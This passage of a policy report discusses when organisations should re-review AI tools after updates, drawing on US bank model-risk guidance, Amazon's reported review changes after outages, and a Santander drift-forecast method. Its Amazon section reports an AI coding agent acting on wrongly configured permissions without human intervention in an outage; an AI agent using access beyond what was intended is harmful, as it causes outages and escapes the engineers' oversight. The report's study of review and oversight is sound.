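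A change to one AI system can cause trouble in another, even if the change is well tested and follows the plan. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and a ward alarm from a different supplier uses that rating to set its sensitivity. The first supplier recalibrates its system under a change plan, and the ratings become more accurate for older patients. But the alarm now receives ratings with a different distribution from those it was tested on, so it may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. An up-to-date register of where the ratings are used would show whom to warn.

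### Guidance for US banks

Banks have managed similar problems with statistical models for much longer. On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced the banks' main US guidance, which dated from 2011 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text treats a model as more "material" the more it affects the bank's business and the more important its purpose. A bank may do little about an immaterial model, but it should monitor for conditions that could make the model material. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls.

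That closely matches the reasoning behind functional continuity review, but the guidance is a weak safeguard. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it wouldn't cover a language model that recommends which loans to refuse. It sets no fixed interval for rechecking models. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

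The regulators think generative AI needs controls, and say a bank's own risk management should determine them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announced a plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The Financial Express notes that such a request doesn't impose new rules.

### How Amazon tightened its reviews

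In March 2026, news reports seemed to show Amazon tightening oversight after expanding its use of AI. The Decoder, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that the company's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted code change. Amazon's shopping site had just had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers checking out for six hours.

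Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. The company says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. However, Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, says that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff discussed them. Because the company and the reports contradict each other, the senior-approval rule isn't a reliable example.

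The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* also relies on reports of internal documents, but it describes a different measure. For 90 days, Amazon would add "controlled friction" to software changes on about 335 critical retail systems. This report could be true even if Amazon is right about the approval rule, because the extra checks need not be specific to AI.

Amazon says AWS introduced several safeguards after the Kiro incident in December 2025, including "mandatory peer review for production access". It blames the incident on a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon's internal users of Kiro hadn't always had a colleague review its output. According to The Stack, an Amazon employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers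 had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

Both accounts could be right. A person set the permissions wrongly, and the mistake mattered more because an agent was acting on them. AWS might have found the problem earlier by asking what the agent could now do and who was checking it. The remedy is hard to judge because Amazon hasn't published what share of problems the new reviews catch, and The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

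Amazon links only one retail incident to an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule requiring approval for AI-written code would not have applied, because the AI influenced the engineer but wrote none of the code.

Amazon's retail division has been expanding its use of AI quickly. Shopifreaks (2026), summarising a document obtained by Business Insider, reports that about 60% of the division's more than 2,100 engineering teams had adopted "AI-native" practices by February, with a target of 80%. The division tracks measures such as active users and weekly deployments per engineer. These would be good triggers for a review, since more deployments per engineer leave less time to check each one. But none of the measures in the summary shows how many errors reviewers miss.

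### Who should decide, and on what evidence

The people who run a tool know it best, but they also benefit from light review. The US bank guidance calls for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. An outside expert whom managers can ignore would lack that standing, while a committee that includes the tool's sponsor would have it but might not be independent.

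In the housing office, the head of casework could have the power to tighten review or suspend the tool immediately. Someone who isn't responsible for the casework budget, such as the head of audit, would have to agree before review is relaxed. Senior managers should also see a list of the decisions the tool now influences, which Erpenbach considers more useful to a board than technical specifications alone.

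A year without visible failures is weak evidence that review can be relaxed, because errors may have gone unnoticed. Even if auditors check 300 approvals and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 80 serious errors in 8,000 monthly approvals. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 approvals without finding a serious error.

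Relaxing review also removes the office's best evidence of whether doing so was a mistake, because caseworkers can't override decisions in files they no longer read. So the office should test the lighter arrangement before adopting it and keep a random audit afterwards. Anthropic at least had a planted-error test to support its change of default in Claude Code.

A permanent change to the level of review should meet the same standard of evidence whether it relaxes or tightens review. A missed error can leave someone without a home, but unnecessary checks take staff time away from other reviews, including those of refusals. Temporary tightening can start with less evidence, provided it has an end date, as Amazon's reported 90-day reset did. Before that date, the office should test whether the extra checks are catching anything.

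### The cost of constant re-approval

If the housing tool's supplier released two updates a month and each one triggered a full review, the reviews would take 300 hours. That is almost as long as caseworkers spend reading the 2,000 recommended refusals, which are the tool's most dangerous output.

Comparing the two versions on closed cases takes much less work. If 15 of 1,000 recommendations differ, someone can read those files in two and a half hours, and the office needs a full review only if the changes look harmful. EU product rules are similar. According to CERRE, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect, even if the modification is substantial.

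This comparison tests only the tool, though. An update could make the tool's explanations more persuasive without changing its recommendations, and caseworkers might then catch fewer errors. The office should therefore plant errors again whenever the wording of the explanations changes noticeably.

Frequent re-approval can also lead to careless review, the problem it is meant to solve. A committee that has approved 24 harmless updates in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The office could test the committee much as it tests caseworkers, by submitting a deliberately worse version as a routine update and blocking its release even if the committee approves it.

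### Can an organisation forecast when to review?

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose calculating review dates in advance. Their method, developed at the bank Santander's AI lab, scores a job from 0 to 1 on four risks of automating it. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation. Because risks change, the method also projects each score forward:

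- Projected score = current score + yearly drift × number of years

| Risk | Yearly drift | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of staff's unwritten knowledge | +0.03 | AI handles the routine cases, so staff get less practice |
| Loss of resilience | −0.02 | AI systems become more reliable |
| Exposure to regulation | +0.05 | More rules require human oversight |
| Loss of trust and social capital | 0 | Reputation changes slowly |

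In their example, a job scores 0.62 for exposure to regulation. After three years the projected score is 0.77, so the organisation may automate the job now but must re-evaluate it in three years. Yet at that rate, the score would pass 0.70 after only about 19 months. The method misses this because it looks only one, three and five years ahead. (It also recommends quarterly re-evaluation of automated jobs, which should catch the problem but makes the forecast much less important.)

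No data support the drift rates yet. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say they set them by internal expert consensus and still need to calibrate them against several years of observations. Their software doesn't yet make the projections. The review date depends heavily on these estimates. The job in the example would need re-evaluation after one year with a drift of 0.10 a year, or after five years with a drift of 0.02. With a drift of 0.01, the score wouldn't reach the threshold within the method's five-year limit.

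The directions may also be wrong. Rules on oversight don't always get stricter. In 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk requirements, and the new US bank guidance left out generative AI. Evidence is mixed on whether experienced people lose skill by working with AI, and Kentucky's judges relied less on their risk assessment over time. A more reliable system could also reduce resilience if people stop practising working without it. And a model update or staff cuts can change the risk suddenly, which a straight line can't represent.

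Writing down a forecast is still useful, because it commits the organisation to a date and a reason that later evidence can contradict. The housing office could eventually replace the guesses with its own measurements. If it planted 200 errors every quarter for two years, it could estimate the yearly change in its catch rate to within about four percentage points. That would be enough to detect a steady fall from 30% to 20% over that period, but not one from 30% to 26%.
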